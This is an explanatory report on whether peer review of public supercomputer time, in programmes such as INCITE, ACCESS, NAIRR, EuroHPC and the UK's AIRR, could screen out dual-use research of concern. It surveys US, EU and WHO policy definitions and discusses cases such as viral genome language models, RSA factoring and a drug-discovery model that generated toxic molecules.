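# Can Scientific Review of Supercomputer Time Catch Dangerous Research?

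## How public supercomputer time is awarded

A supercomputer consists of thousands of machines, or nodes, that work together on one problem. Governments pay for many of the biggest and open them to outside researchers, who use them to simulate exploding stars, the climate, proteins and engines, and increasingly to train artificial intelligence (AI) models. Most of these researchers pay nothing. They apply for an allocation, an award of time on the machine that usually comes without money. Centres count the time in node-hours (one node for one hour) or GPU-hours (one graphics processor for one hour).

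For the larger requests, scientists read and score a written proposal before the work can start. Their task is to find the best science, but they also see each project before it runs. This makes their review an obvious place to look for research that could do serious damage if misused, such as a simulation that shows how a virus could spread more easily. Whether the review could catch such a project depends first on who reads what, when they read it, and who can refuse the request.

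Centres hold these competitions because they cannot grant every request. Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, has 9,856 nodes and a peak speed of about two billion billion calculations a second. Berrill, Bykov and Ghadar report in *2027 INCITE Proposal Writing Webinar* that applicants to the US Department of Energy's INCITE programme requested 82 million node-hours on Frontier for 2026 and received 37 million. On Aurora, a machine of the same class at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, applicants requested 53 million and received 29.3 million. Berrill and colleagues tell applicants that an average award is worth several million dollars.

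Programmes differ in detail, but the usual process starts with a call for proposals, which sets out who may apply, how much time they may ask for and what they must write. Staff check that the applicant is eligible and that the proposal fits the call. In merit review, experts then score the proposal for scientific quality, likely impact and the team's ability. Separately, the computing centre's staff usually make a technical assessment of whether the project can use the machine well. A committee or a group of officials weighs the results and decides how much time each project gets. The principal investigator (PI), who leads the project and answers for it, accepts a user agreement, often together with the PI's institution, and the accounts open. After that, the PI must report to the programme on how the team used its time.

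### The main programmes

INCITE (Innovative and Novel Computational Impact on Theory and Experiment) awards up to 60% of the available time on Frontier and Aurora. The Department of Energy (DOE) runs it through the two computing centres that operate those machines. Applicants can come from universities, national laboratories, companies and federal agencies, inside or outside the United States, whatever the source of their funding. Awards last one to three years. A committee of the programme manager and the centres' directors and senior managers chooses the projects, based mainly on the reviewers' rankings, and DOE must then approve each one. Another 30% of the time goes through a second DOE competition, the ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge. The centres' directors award most of the last 10% at their own discretion, at any time of year.

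ACCESS is a shared entry point to supercomputers at US universities and other centres, many of which the US National Science Foundation (NSF) pays for fully or partly. A team called RAMPS manages the awards under policies that NSF approves. A project's leader must work or study at a US institution and be at least a graduate student. Companies may apply if they are willing to publish their work. Colleagues abroad may use an allocation, subject to US restricted-party lists, but generally may not lead one.

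Scrutiny at ACCESS grows with the size of the request. The smallest tier, Explore, requires only an abstract, and the next, Discover, requires a one-page description. Accelerate requires a proposal of three to five pages, and members of a volunteer review committee read it. For Maximize, the tier for the largest requests, the committee meets twice a year, discusses each proposal and recommends an amount of time without considering how much is available. RAMPS and the computing centres then make any cuts. The centre that runs a machine can also decline a project that does not suit it.

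ACCESS's awards end on 30 April 2027. According to the minutes in ACCESS's *2026-06-01* (2026), NSF intends to fund the key operations for one more year while it transfers them to a new operator, which it had not yet announced.

The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) started as a pilot in January 2024. NSF leads it, together with DOE and more than 25 private-sector partners, and it offers AI models and data as well as computing time. The pilot's call, which Argonne's computing centre (ALCF) publishes as *NAIRR Program*, is open to US-based researchers and educators at universities, non-profits and public agencies, and to start-ups and small businesses with federal grants. Applicants who submit a request by the 15th of a month get an answer by the end of that month, and successful ones get twelve months of access. By September 2026 the pilot had supported more than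 800 projects, according to NSF, which was then setting up an operations centre to turn it into lasting infrastructure. The San Diego Supercomputer Center leads the new centre with the Texas Advanced Computing Center, on a five-year award of $35 million (Bruch 2026, *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*).

From 2010, PRACE (the Partnership for Advanced Computing in Europe) ran a common peer review for Europe's leading supercomputers. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, through which the European Union and participating countries buy supercomputers together, took over the review at the end of 2022. National computing centres operate the EuroHPC machines, and EuroHPC awards between 35% and 50% of the time on them, according to its *Access to EuroHPC Systems*. Universities, companies and public bodies in the EU or an associated country may apply, and access is free.

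EuroHPC gives small awards for testing and developing code after only a technical check. Scientific experts also review proposals for its two large modes of general scientific computing. Regular Access offers up to 1.8 million node-hours and Extreme Scale Access up to 3 million, according to the National Competence Centre in HPC's *Access to the EuroHPC JU Supercomputers* (2025). A committee of scientists and engineers ranks the Regular Access proposals and recommends awards (EuroHPC JU, 2025). The Governing Board makes the final decision. EuroHPC JU's *Documents* include the board's decisions approving the selected Regular Access projects in July 2026 and the Extreme Scale ones in November.

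The UK's AI Research Resource (AIRR) consists of two machines, Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol and Zenith at the University of Cambridge. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funder, awards time on them jointly with the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. Until July 2026, UKRI's partner was the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, whose work the government then split among other departments (*Machinery of government changes fact sheet*, 2026). Researchers at UK universities, companies and other organisations may apply.

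UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*, the call for AIRR's Gateway route, offers projects up to 10,000 GPU-hours after a "light touch review" by one member of staff. For the large awards of 2026, between 50,000 and 1.4 million GPU-hours, the government's *AI open access call* used distributed peer review, in which each applicant reviewed up to five other applicants' proposals. Both routes sort applications into three tiers and use a partial lottery within the top two if there isn't enough computer time. UKRI and ministry staff make the final decision.

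### One proposal in the 2026 INCITE round

Gaute Hagen, a physicist at Oak Ridge, led one of the new proposals in INCITE's 2026 round. The project computes the structure of atomic nuclei and the reactions between them from first principles. It is ordinary basic physics, and the proposal followed the programme's standard route.

The call closed on 16 June 2025 with 142 proposals, 122 of them new and 20 from teams seeking to renew an award. The main narrative of an INCITE proposal can run to 15 pages, and the team adds a management plan, biographical sketches and a table of milestones with the node-hours each one needs. That year, INCITE grouped 109 reviewers from around the world into panels by field. The reviewers judged the science, the method, the team and whether the request was reasonable. Staff at Oak Ridge and Argonne assessed whether each project was technically ready for the machine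 its team had requested.

The panels found about 125 of the 142 proposals (88%) meritorious, but INCITE made only 75 awards. About 50 meritorious proposals therefore received no award, while only about 17 proposals fell short on merit. Renewals did far better than new proposals: 19 of 20 succeeded, compared with 56 of 122. In a round like this, the reviewers' scores mainly rank good projects against one another. Identifying a project that should not run at all is a separate task, and a high impact score does not show whether a project should run.

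The awards committee started with the top-ranked projects, used the technical assessments to check that they were ready, and decided how much time each would get. When machine time is short, the committee can grant only enough for some of a project's milestones. Teams can appeal over a procedural or clerical error but not over the scientific judgement.

Hagen's team received more time than average on both Frontier and Aurora. INCITE (2026) lists its award as 1,000,000 node-hours on Frontier, 1,200,000 on Aurora and 200,000 on Polaris, a smaller machine at Argonne. The average award that year was 827,000 node-hours on Frontier and 871,000 on Aurora. A million node-hours is equivalent to using all of Frontier for a little over four days. Other teams got less. OLCF (2026), the Oak Ridge centre, announced 470,000 node-hours on Frontier for Brant Robertson of the University of California, Santa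 Cruz, to study the thin gas between galaxies.

A team that wins an award can use the machine only after each of its institutions has signed the centre's user agreement. The centres also bar some information from their systems, including classified material and information about the development of nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. During the project, the PI reports every quarter on milestones and publications. A team with a multiyear award must apply for renewal every year, and reviewers then ask whether it met its milestones and whether the scope of the work has changed.

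### Review as a screen for hazardous projects

A hazardous project is one whose results someone could readily misuse to cause serious harm, whatever the applicant intends. For example, a team might compute how a virus could escape human antibodies in order to design a better vaccine, but its results could also help someone trying to make a more dangerous virus. Government policies on "dual-use research of concern" cover a narrower set of cases.

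The case for relying on merit review to catch such projects is a simple one. Experts in the right fields already read the proposals, they do so before the computation starts, and the programme can already turn a project down. Nobody would have to create a new body or a new procedure. For the review to stop a given hazardous project, though, six things must all be true of it:

1. The project goes through review.
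2. Its proposal reveals the hazard.
3. A reviewer recognises the hazard.
4. That reviewer reports it.
5. Someone with the authority to act does so.
6. The work that the team later runs is the work that the reviewers read.

INCITE has some of what it would need to catch dangerous research. Both the awards committee and DOE can refuse a project. The quarterly reports and yearly renewals give the centres a chance to notice that a team has drifted from its plan, although these checks are meant to find missed milestones and changes of scope, and they depend largely on what the PI chooses to write. The reviewers are senior experts, but INCITE asks them to judge a project's merit, which can be high even if the project is hazardous.

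The screen fails if any one of its premises fails. If a team gets its time from a centre's director, the proposal may never reach a virologist who would easily see the danger. A reviewer may write a clear warning to a programme manager who does not know whom to ask about it. Or the panel may rightly approve a harmless study, and the team may then use its account for something else.

Small failure rates also compound. Suppose each of the six premises holds for 90% of the hazardous projects for which the earlier premises held. The review then catches 0.9⁶, or about 53%, of hazardous projects and misses nearly half, even though each step looks reliable. The weakest premise also limits the share that the review can catch. If only one in ten hazardous projects goes through scientific review, the review can catch at most one in ten, however good the reviewers are.

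## What counts as dual-use research of concern in computing

A reviewer can report a hazard only after the programme has decided what counts as one. The usual label, "dual-use", has three meanings in research administration, and a reviewer who reads a call for proposals with the wrong meaning in mind will flag the wrong proposals.

### Three meanings of "dual-use"

Dual-use research of concern (DURC) is legitimate research whose results someone could readily misapply to cause serious harm. Much life sciences research has some potential for misuse, according to the US National Institutes of Health's *Implementation of the U.S. Government Policy for Institutional Oversight* (2014). The words "of concern" limit the term to the small part of that research where misuse would be grave.

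Defence ministries and many research funders call a technology "dual-use" if it has both civilian and military applications, whether or not it is hazardous. A weather model is dual-use in this sense because both farmers and air forces need forecasts.

The third meaning comes from export control. Governments keep lists of goods, software and technical information that may need an export licence. In the United States, the Export Administration Regulations deal mainly with items that have both civilian and military uses, while separate rules cover weapons. Evidently to prevent confusion, the *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) explains that "dual use" in its text does not indicate which rules govern an export.

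A project can fall under any one of these headings without falling under the others. Computing which mutations would let a common virus escape immunity could be DURC, but if a university team does the work and publishes everything, it has no obvious military customer, and US export rules generally exempt research results that a team intends to publish. An open-source weather model has military uses but needs no licence, and it is hard to see how anyone would cause a disaster with it. Missile guidance software needs a licence although it has no civilian use, and the harm it does is its purpose rather than a misuse. A study of how anthrax spores drift through a city might fall under all three headings if an army paid for it and kept the results unpublished.

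### The US definition from 2004 to 2024

The American definition of DURC began in laboratory biology and still mostly concerns it. In *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), a committee of the US National Academies led by the geneticist Gerald Fink listed seven kinds of experiment that deserved expert discussion before anyone did them, including making a vaccine ineffective and making a pathogen more transmissible. The Fink report was not binding, but the government took up its suggestion of an advisory board for biosecurity, and later policies adapted that board's definition of DURC.

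The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research* set rules for federal agencies in March 2012. It defines dual-use research of concern (DURC) as life sciences research that "can be reasonably anticipated" to provide knowledge, information, products or technologies that someone could directly misapply. The misuse must pose a significant threat with broad potential consequences, for example to public health, agriculture or national security. The definition is wide, and it explicitly includes bioinformatics and modelling in the life sciences.

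Agencies had to review far less than that. The policy covered a project only if it involved one of 15 agents and toxins, such as Ebola virus or botulinum toxin, and produced, aimed to produce or was likely to produce one of seven effects, most of which resemble those on the Fink committee's list. An agency that found DURC could ask for changes to the design or, in extreme cases, classify the work or refuse to fund it. But a computer study could fit the definition of DURC without any agency having to review it.

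In September 2014, a companion policy from the U.S. government (2014) extended the duty to research institutions. It applied to any institution that received federal money for life sciences research and worked with one of the 15 agents, whoever funded that work. Beforehand, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) had asked the public whether the policy should also cover in silico (computational) experiments on the biology of the listed agents.

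Few commenters addressed whether the policy should cover in silico research. OSTP's *Response to Comments and Notice of Final Action* (2014) reports 38 comments from 27 organisations and individuals. Two supported including in silico work, and two more asked for guidance in case it was included. OSTP kept the narrow scope because many institutions had never done this kind of oversight before. It also said the policy applied only to research that "directly involves" unweakened forms of the agents. The policy therefore did not cover a simulation of Ebola, which does not use the virus itself.

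The May 2024 policy merged these two policies with a 2017 framework for pathogens that could cause a pandemic. It lengthened the list of agents and divided the research it covered into two categories. Category 1 was DURC that involved a listed agent and one of nine effects, such as greater virulence. Category 2 was work that could give a pathogen enhanced pandemic potential. Agencies that fund or sponsor such research were to write the rules into their awards, which would bind institutions and principal investigators.

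Computation now had its own section, but it was only advisory. The government encouraged institutions to oversee in silico research, whatever its funding, if it could lead to models "directly enabling the design" of an enhanced pandemic pathogen or a novel agent. At least one institution acted on the advice. The Van Andel Institute, a biomedical research centre in Michigan, included a procedure for purely computational DURC in its internal policy, *Dual Use Research of Concern* (2025).

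The 2024 policy made investigators and their institutions, rather than the scientists who scored proposals, responsible for finding the hazard. The PI was to notify the agency of possible DURC when submitting the proposal. The agency then completed its merit review. The institution's own review body checked the PI's assessment and weighed the risks only if the agency was considering an award.

### The 2025 order and the 2026 policy

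The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May President Trump signed an executive order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025), which gave OSTP 120 days to revise or replace the policy. In *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives*, Gillum, Knight and Vogel (2025) describe the policy as "quickly rescinded", though the order only called for a successor.

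The order's own category is "dangerous gain-of-function research", which means making an infectious agent or toxin more dangerous in one of seven ways. The order does not mention computational research. It requires agencies to put compliance terms into every life-science contract and grant, and a violation can make an institution ineligible for federal life-science grants for up to five years.

Biologists had already noticed this gap. A month before the order, NSF sponsored a workshop on publishing computational biology. The National Academies' record of the workshop, *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025), explains that DURC policies concentrate on physical laboratory work and are little help in weighing the risks and benefits of what computational studies produce. Workshop participants examined gaps in determining who is responsible for reducing the various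 risks.

The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated 20 July 2026, more than ten months after the deadline. NIH announced it on 28 July in *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). The policy supersedes the 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024 documents and does not define DURC. It bars federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, and allows funding for "potential" cases only after an independent body has confirmed that they fall outside that category. It also drops the list of agents, so any microbe or biological toxin that can cause disease or other specified harm may count.

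The policy binds PIs who receive or apply for federal life-science funds, institutions that receive them, and agencies that "conduct, fund, or support" such research. If a proposal includes a plan to create or modify an agent, and the result would be gain-of-function research, the policy applies even if the idea came from a computer. Purely computational research "is not prohibited", even if its purpose is to design new forms of biological agents, unless it involves an entity of concern, broadly a country, institution or person abroad that the government considers a security risk. OSTP is to convene a group to monitor AI in biology. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) points out that the policy does not ban AI in hazardous biological projects.

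"Not prohibited" is a little weaker than "exempt", because a computational biologist who applies for a federal grant must still attest in writing whether the project is gain-of-function research, and the policy's definition of life sciences research includes bioinformatics. On a natural reading, though, the applicant could honestly answer "no" for a model that designs new viruses, as long as nobody in the project plans to make one. The drafters accept that knowledge can be dangerous, yet they do not restrict most of the computational work that produces it. They list an information hazard, a risk that arises from spreading true information, among the possible serious consequences of research, and they tell PIs to consider "informational" risks.

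Scientists have complained about the wording more generally, and even some who favour tighter regulation fear that it is too vague to clarify which studies the government will support, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). Much depends on guidance from each agency. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) describes implementation as work in progress, and institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their review bodies. The 2025 order's suspension of funding continues until the agencies have issued their guidance and the new review is in place. A separate draft biosafety policy, on which NIH (2026) took comments until October, would cover biomedical research "in laboratory settings", so it would not close the gap for computational research either.

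### Whether computer time alone is enough

None of these policies specifically addresses supercomputer allocations. They rely mostly on funding conditions because they have few other means of enforcement. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025), no overarching federal law backs the oversight of laboratory biosafety and biosecurity with enforceable penalties, and federal policy generally does not cover privately funded research.

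Computer time alone probably triggers no obligations under the 2026 policy. The policy defines an award as "the provision of funds", and its penalties apply to contracts, grants, cooperative agreements and Other Transactions, a flexible form of federal agreement. Read literally, this excludes INCITE and ACCESS allocations, which come as computer time. One could argue otherwise. DOE gives INCITE teams node-hours worth several million dollars on average, so it would be strange to deny that it "supports" their research, and the user agreement each institution signs is a kind of contract. But "supports" is a single general verb in the policy's list of covered agencies, which is a weak basis for a duty to screen, especially when the same document defines an award as money.

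The researcher's employer matters more. Imagine that three biologists each win the same number of node-hours for the same simulation:

- At a university with NIH grants, the 2026 policy requires the institution to evaluate the project against its definitions, because it covers all life sciences research there. The university would have to do this if the biologist ran the simulation on a laptop.
- At a start-up with no federal money, the government only "strongly encourages" equivalent oversight, and only for the kinds of research that the policy defines.
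- At a DOE laboratory such as Argonne, the biologist counts as a federally funded investigator even though a contractor runs the laboratory.

If the project is purely computational, all three can normally go ahead, though the involvement of an entity of concern could change that. INCITE accepts applicants from outside the United States, and the policy does not settle whether node-hours count as federal support. The answer could determine whether DOE may give time to a computational biologist at a listed foreign institution.

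### Definitions in Europe and at the WHO

The World Health Organization (WHO) defines DURC more broadly, as research with a clear intended benefit that someone could easily misapply to do harm. It says that the term usually refers to the life sciences but that the principles also apply to other fields, including information technology. WHO's guidance is voluntary for both governments and researchers.

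The European Union distinguishes dual-use items from hazardous research more clearly than the United States does. Its 2021 export regulation uses "dual-use" only for items, including software and technology, with both civil and military uses. The European Commission's ethics guidance for grant applicants uses the term "potential misuse" for hazardous research. This term covers materials, methods, technologies and knowledge, and the examples include surveillance tools that could restrict civil liberties, which no US policy on DURC would cover. UK law does not define DURC, but three of the country's large biomedical funders have had a joint policy on "research misuse" since 2005, and it does not depend on a list of agents.

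Under the WHO or EU wording, a computing project can be a concern without any connection to biology, but the wording is vague. An American official in 2013 could check a proposal against a list of 15 agents and toxins, while a reviewer using the WHO definition has to decide what counts as "easily" misapplied.

### Four cases

**A language model for viral genomes.** In *GenSLMs* (2022), Zvyagin, Brace and colleagues described language models that learn from genetic sequences instead of text. The Argonne-led team trained them on more than 110 million gene sequences from microbes and then on 1.5 million genomes of SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19. The team wanted to identify worrying variants early. Some of the work ran on Argonne's Polaris supercomputer.

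The models are bioinformatics, so they count as "life sciences" under every US policy. Whether they were DURC depends on how directly someone could use a model of viral evolution to cause harm, and virologists could reasonably disagree about that. No agency had to ask them, because SARS-CoV-2 was not on the list of 15 agents that applied in 2022 and the project handled no virus. The 2024 policy would at most have encouraged Argonne to look at the project, and the 2026 policy does not prohibit such work. The project has no particular military use, and publishing the results took them outside US export control.

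**The factoring of RSA-240.** RSA encryption is secure only as long as nobody can split a very large number into its two prime factors. In December 2019, Boudot, Gaudry and colleagues factored RSA-240, a 795-bit challenge number, partly with PRACE time on a supercomputer at Jülich in Germany. The calculation took about 900 core-years, the work of one processor core for 900 years. People can use results like this to decide which keys to retire, but attackers can also use them to estimate how much computing they would need to break a key.

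No US policy on DURC could apply, because factoring is not a life science. Factoring has an obvious military use in reading other forces' encrypted messages. Export lists include equipment for breaking encryption, but generally exempt published research and software that anyone can download. The WHO definition might apply, though 795 bits was already well below the 2,048 or more that most current systems use. The hazard depends on which keys are still in service, which changes from year to year.

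The same team factored RSA-250, an 829-bit number, in February 2020. The team's software is open source, so anyone with enough computers can try to factor a larger number. Some old systems still use 1,024-bit keys, and a reviewer for a public call might well consider a proposal to factor a number of that size hazardous. Refusing the project computer time would achieve little if a company or a government could do the same work on its own machines.

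**A drug-discovery model and toxic molecules.** In *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues reported that a company's model for finding medicines could also generate poisons. In less than six hours on the company's server, it produced some 40,000 candidate molecules, including known nerve agents. The researchers did not synthesize any of them. They had run the test for a Swiss conference on new technology and chemical and biological weapons, and wrote that they had not previously thought much about misuse.

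The US DURC policies don't cover this work. They apply only to research involving a biological agent or biological toxin, and a synthetic nerve agent is neither. Most people would still call it a clear example of DURC, since it is life sciences research whose results could plausibly threaten public health. Export law comes closer to covering it, because it can apply to unpublished technical data about chemical weapons as well as the chemicals. If the company had requested public computer time for its ordinary work, the proposal would have described a search for medicines.

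In June 2025 the UK government's *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025) offered researchers time on Isambard-AI in four priority areas: fundamental AI research, biosciences, materials discovery, and "AI for defence and national security". Applicants had one week to apply. A panel of AI researchers was to judge how well each project fitted its area, how ambitious it was, and whether the team had the experience and the need for so many GPUs. The published criteria do not include misuse.

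The defence strand is designed for work with both civil and military uses, so a reviewer who understands "dual-use" in that sense would flag every project in it, even one that only translates documents or schedules vehicle repairs. A project in the biosciences strand is more likely to meet a definition of DURC. Export rules could affect projects in either strand, depending on what the team shares and with whom.

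### General-purpose AI and cybersecurity

The definitions work best when an expert can foresee a project's specific result. Under the 2024 and 2026 policies, a dangerous outcome counts if specialists in the field would expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood". That test is workable for an experiment on influenza but close to useless for a team that wants to train a general-purpose language model, because the same model may write poetry, debug code and answer questions about pathogens, and nobody knows how well it will do any of these until the training is over. It is also unclear who the specialists would be, and the training run is not life sciences research, even if the finished model can answer questions about biology. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) treats the biological risks of general-purpose models and the governance of specialised biological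 AI tools as separate problems.

Some governments have used the amount of computation as a stand-in for hazard. A US executive order of October 2023 set reporting thresholds of 10²⁶ operations for AI models in general and 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. GenSLMs used about 1.6 × 10²¹ operations, roughly one sixtieth of the biological threshold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" above 10²⁵ operations, and it exempts models whose sole purpose is scientific research.

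Even large public allocations can fall short of these numbers. The biggest award in the UK's 2026 open call was 1.4 million GPU-hours. A GPU like those in the 2025 call can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a typical training run achieves perhaps 40% of that. At that rate, the whole award would yield 1.4 × 10⁶ × 3,600 × 4 × 10¹⁴, or about 2 × 10²⁴ operations, a fifth of the EU threshold. A team could also use a tiny fraction of the award to adapt a powerful model that someone else had trained. Reviewers can therefore use the threshold to identify very large runs, but not to judge whether a smaller one is safe.

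Cybersecurity has even less guidance. The US definition of DURC covers threats to national security only when they come from the life sciences, so it excludes a model that finds flaws in hospital software, however much damage an attacker could do with it. A list of dangerous experiments would also be hard to write, because defenders and attackers look for the same flaws with the same methods. The field's main safeguard is coordinated disclosure, in which researchers tell a product's maker about a flaw and allow time for a repair before they publish. This applies only after a flaw is found, so a computing programme that wanted its reviewers to judge whether a project should get a million GPU-hours to look for flaws would have to write its own test.

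## What current calls ask of applicants and reviewers

For the 2027 round, INCITE gives reviewers five groups of questions and a rating scale, none of which concerns misuse, ethics or safety. ACCESS's review criteria also omit these subjects, as did the criteria in the NAIRR pilot's first call. The UK's AIRR scores applicants on "ethical or responsible research", but its call does not mention misuse.

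Computing centres and funders also check projects separately from merit review. They ban information about weapons and look for export-controlled technology, and EuroHPC has made applicants promise not to use their results for military purposes. These checks could stop some dangerous work, but they rely heavily on what applicants declare and mostly cover weapons, exports and military users rather than the misuse of legitimate research.

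### INCITE's questionnaire

INCITE assigns each proposal to one primary and two secondary reviewers, and the panel then meets to discuss it and settle the ratings. The reviewers judge five things:

1. The merit of the project: how important the problem is, how likely a large allocation is to produce "high-impact advances", how the work compares with other research in the field, and what its "broader impact" would be.
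2. The method: whether it should lead to valid conclusions, whether the team uses the best algorithms and data techniques, and whether the milestones are clear.
3. The team: how well qualified its members are, and whether they are all in place or the project still has to hire.
4. The request for computer time: whether the project needs so large a machine, and whether the estimate of node-hours is reasonable.
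5. The timeline, if the team wants more than one year: whether the likely impact justifies a longer award, and whether each year has clear goals.

A reviewer worried about misuse could most easily raise it under "broader impact", since impact can include harm. But the only example INCITE gives there is the economic or strategic benefit to a company. Its rating scale counts impact only in a project's favor, so a reviewer can't use it to record that an excellent project should not run. "Excellent" is for research that answers a high-impact question or opens a new area, with a well-developed method and a team of top experts, while "Poor" is for research with little impact, an incomplete method or a weak team.

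The team that wants to compute how a virus could escape human antibodies might have a sound method and lead its field. A reviewer who answered every question honestly would then rate its proposal "Excellent", however easily someone could misuse the results. The reviewer could warn about misuse in the comments, but would have to think of it unprompted.

Nothing prompts applicants to discuss misuse either. INCITE publishes the reviewers' questionnaire, and Berrill and colleagues advise applicants to look at it, so a sensible applicant writes a proposal that answers it. INCITE's *New Proposal Preparation Instructions for Authors* suggest about four pages on the significance of the research, six on its objectives and milestones, and five on technical matters. They call potential impact "the predominant determinant for awards" and do not require a statement about misuse. A team could add one,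 but that would leave less of the 15 pages for making the case for its project.

### ACCESS and the NAIRR pilot

INCITE's reviewers at least discuss whether the research is worth doing. ACCESS mainly asks its reviewers whether the team will use the machines well, which three of its four criteria cover: whether the methods suit the research objectives, whether the planned computations are necessary and sufficient to answer the research questions, and whether the team has chosen suitable machines and will use them efficiently.

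The fourth criterion concerns the project's funding. If a grant that has already passed merit review supports the work, ACCESS's reviewers do not assess the work's intellectual content again. They check only that the request fits the grant's objectives, that the size of the request is in proportion to the funding, and that the team has enough people to do the work.

This rule saves effort and spares researchers from having to justify the same work twice. It also leaves any judgement about hazard to whoever awarded the grant. A funder with a good misuse procedure may have dealt with the problem before ACCESS sees the request, but if the funder never considered misuse, nobody at ACCESS has the job of doing so. Comparing the request with the grant could still help if a team asked for time for something its funder had not approved.

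When no reviewed grant supports a project, ACCESS's reviewers assess its intellectual merit using NSF's criteria, in more depth for larger requests. NSF also judges its own grant proposals on "broader impacts", meaning their benefits to society. ACCESS does not include that criterion, so its reviewers lack even the opportunity INCITE's reviewers have to consider a project's effects on society.

The NAIRR Pilot's initial call limited the project description to three pages and listed six review criteria. Reviewers considered whether the project fitted the call's theme, whether it was ready to make progress soon, whether its approach was feasible, whether it needed the Pilot's resources, whether the team had experience with advanced computing, and how much computing and data the project would use.

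The theme of that call was "Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI", but a project on AI safety can itself be hazardous. One of the topics was making models less vulnerable to attack. Researchers who study this usually begin by developing attacks that work, and some of those attacks may also work on models the public already uses. Such a project would have scored well for theme, and none of the other five criteria covered how the team would handle what it found.

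### EuroHPC and national programmes

EuroHPC uses numerical pass marks. In its call for AI and data-intensive applications, EuroHPC JU (2024) had two independent experts score each proposal from 0 to 5 for excellence, for innovation and impact, and for the quality and efficiency of its implementation. A proposal needed at least 3 on each criterion and at least 10 in total, so one that scored 3 on every criterion would fail. A more recent call, for AI in science and collaborative EU projects, uses the same criteria, according to EuroHPC JU.

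EuroHPC's 2024 call briefly defines "excellence" as the project's quality and merit, "innovation and impact" as its novelty and potential contributions, and "implementation" as the feasibility of the work plan. These definitions do not cover ethics or misuse. An expert could block a hazardous proposal by scoring it below 3 on one of these criteria, but if the science was good, that score would be false, and the applicants would then try to improve a part of the proposal that didn't need it.

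A smaller deduction would have had no effect. In that call, proposals that passed got computer time in the order they arrived, until the time ran out. If an expert had doubts about a project and lowered its total from 14 to 11, the team would still have received the same allocation at the same place in the queue.

At least one national programme uses a similar scale. IT4Innovations, the Czech national supercomputing centre, aims to have two anonymous experts in the project's field score each category from 0 to 5. One category in its *Evaluation Guidelines for Institutional and Community Access Applications*, "scientific readiness", covers the applicants' past achievements, the potential for innovation and the expected scientific advances. Reviewers can write up to 1,000 characters, or roughly 150 words, on each category. That is enough to point out an outdated method, but it leaves little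 room to explain why a good project might be dangerous.

### AIRR's ethics criterion

The UK's criteria for the large AIRR awards of 2026 were different. According to the *AI open access call*, reviewers were to judge:

- how well the project fitted the government's priority areas and how credible its expected results were
- how ambitious or novel it was, or whether it offered a significant opportunity that depended on AIRR
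- whether the team had used GPUs before and now needed more of them to make progress
- what ethical or responsible-research considerations it raised, and how the team would manage them

The last criterion had no equivalent in the published criteria for the government's June 2025 Isambard-AI call. A year later, every applicant had to write about the project's ethics, and every reviewer had to score the answer. A reviewer who thought a project excellent but hazardous could honestly give it high scores for ambition and credibility and a low score for ethics.

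"Responsible research and innovation" is a weak test for misuse because it covers so much. The term usually means thinking ahead about how research will affect society. An applicant who wants to train a model on patients' records and protein sequences could write sensibly about privacy, bias and energy use, never mention that the model might help design a toxin, and still deserve a good score. The call's priority areas included engineering biology and medical research, where this omission would matter most.

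The call gives no weights for the four criteria and no separate minimum for ethics, so a very strong project could perhaps make up for a poor answer on ethics. Applicants also had to supply information under the heading "trusted research and innovation", which in UK policy mainly refers to protecting research from hostile states and other foreign interference. Reviewers did not score that part. The reviewers were other applicants for GPU time and were not chosen for their knowledge of misuse.

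| Call | What reviewers judge | How they rate a proposal | Closest criterion to misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| INCITE, 2027 | Merit, method, team, computing request, and timeline for multiyear projects | Excellent, Very Good, Good or Poor | "Broader impact" |
| ACCESS, current policy | Method, research plan, efficient use, fit with supporting grants | For the largest requests, a recommended amount of time | None; intellectual merit if no reviewed grant supports the work |
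| NAIRR pilot, initial call | Theme, readiness, feasibility, need, experience, resource estimate | No scale in the call | Fit with the theme of safe and trustworthy AI |
| EuroHPC, AI and data-intensive call, 2024 | Excellence; innovation and impact; implementation | 0 to 5 on each; at least 3 on each and 10 in total | "Innovation and impact" |
| AIRR, open access call, 2026 | Fit and credibility, ambition, need for GPUs, ethics | Three tiers, with a partial lottery | Ethical or responsible research, and how the team will manage it |

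### Weapons information at Oak Ridge

Among the checks outside merit review, Oak Ridge's ban on weapons work comes closest to a rule against dangerous research. OLCF's *Computing Policy* prohibits using the centre's machines to store, manipulate or remotely access national security information, a category in which it includes classified material, some kinds of nuclear information, and the design or development of nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. The text is old, appearing alongside scheduling rules for Titan, a supercomputer that Oak Ridge switched off in 2019, but Berrill and colleagues gave applicants for 2027 much the same list.

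Oak Ridge worded the ban as a rule about data. The rule clearly covers a file that describes how to build a bomb, but it may not cover a study of how a toxin keeps its shape in heat. A team might do that study to design an antidote, even if the results could also help someone use the toxin as a weapon. Because dual-use research of concern (DURC) has a legitimate purpose, most of it would fall outside a ban on designing weapons.

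The centre also relies on researchers to apply the ban to their own work. Whoever owns the information must categorise it correctly, and PIs are "strictly responsible for knowing" whether their projects generate any of the prohibited kinds. This works only if the PI is honest and recognises the problem. A well-meaning PI may never have thought about how someone else could use the results, as was true of Urbina and colleagues before they tested their drug-discovery model.

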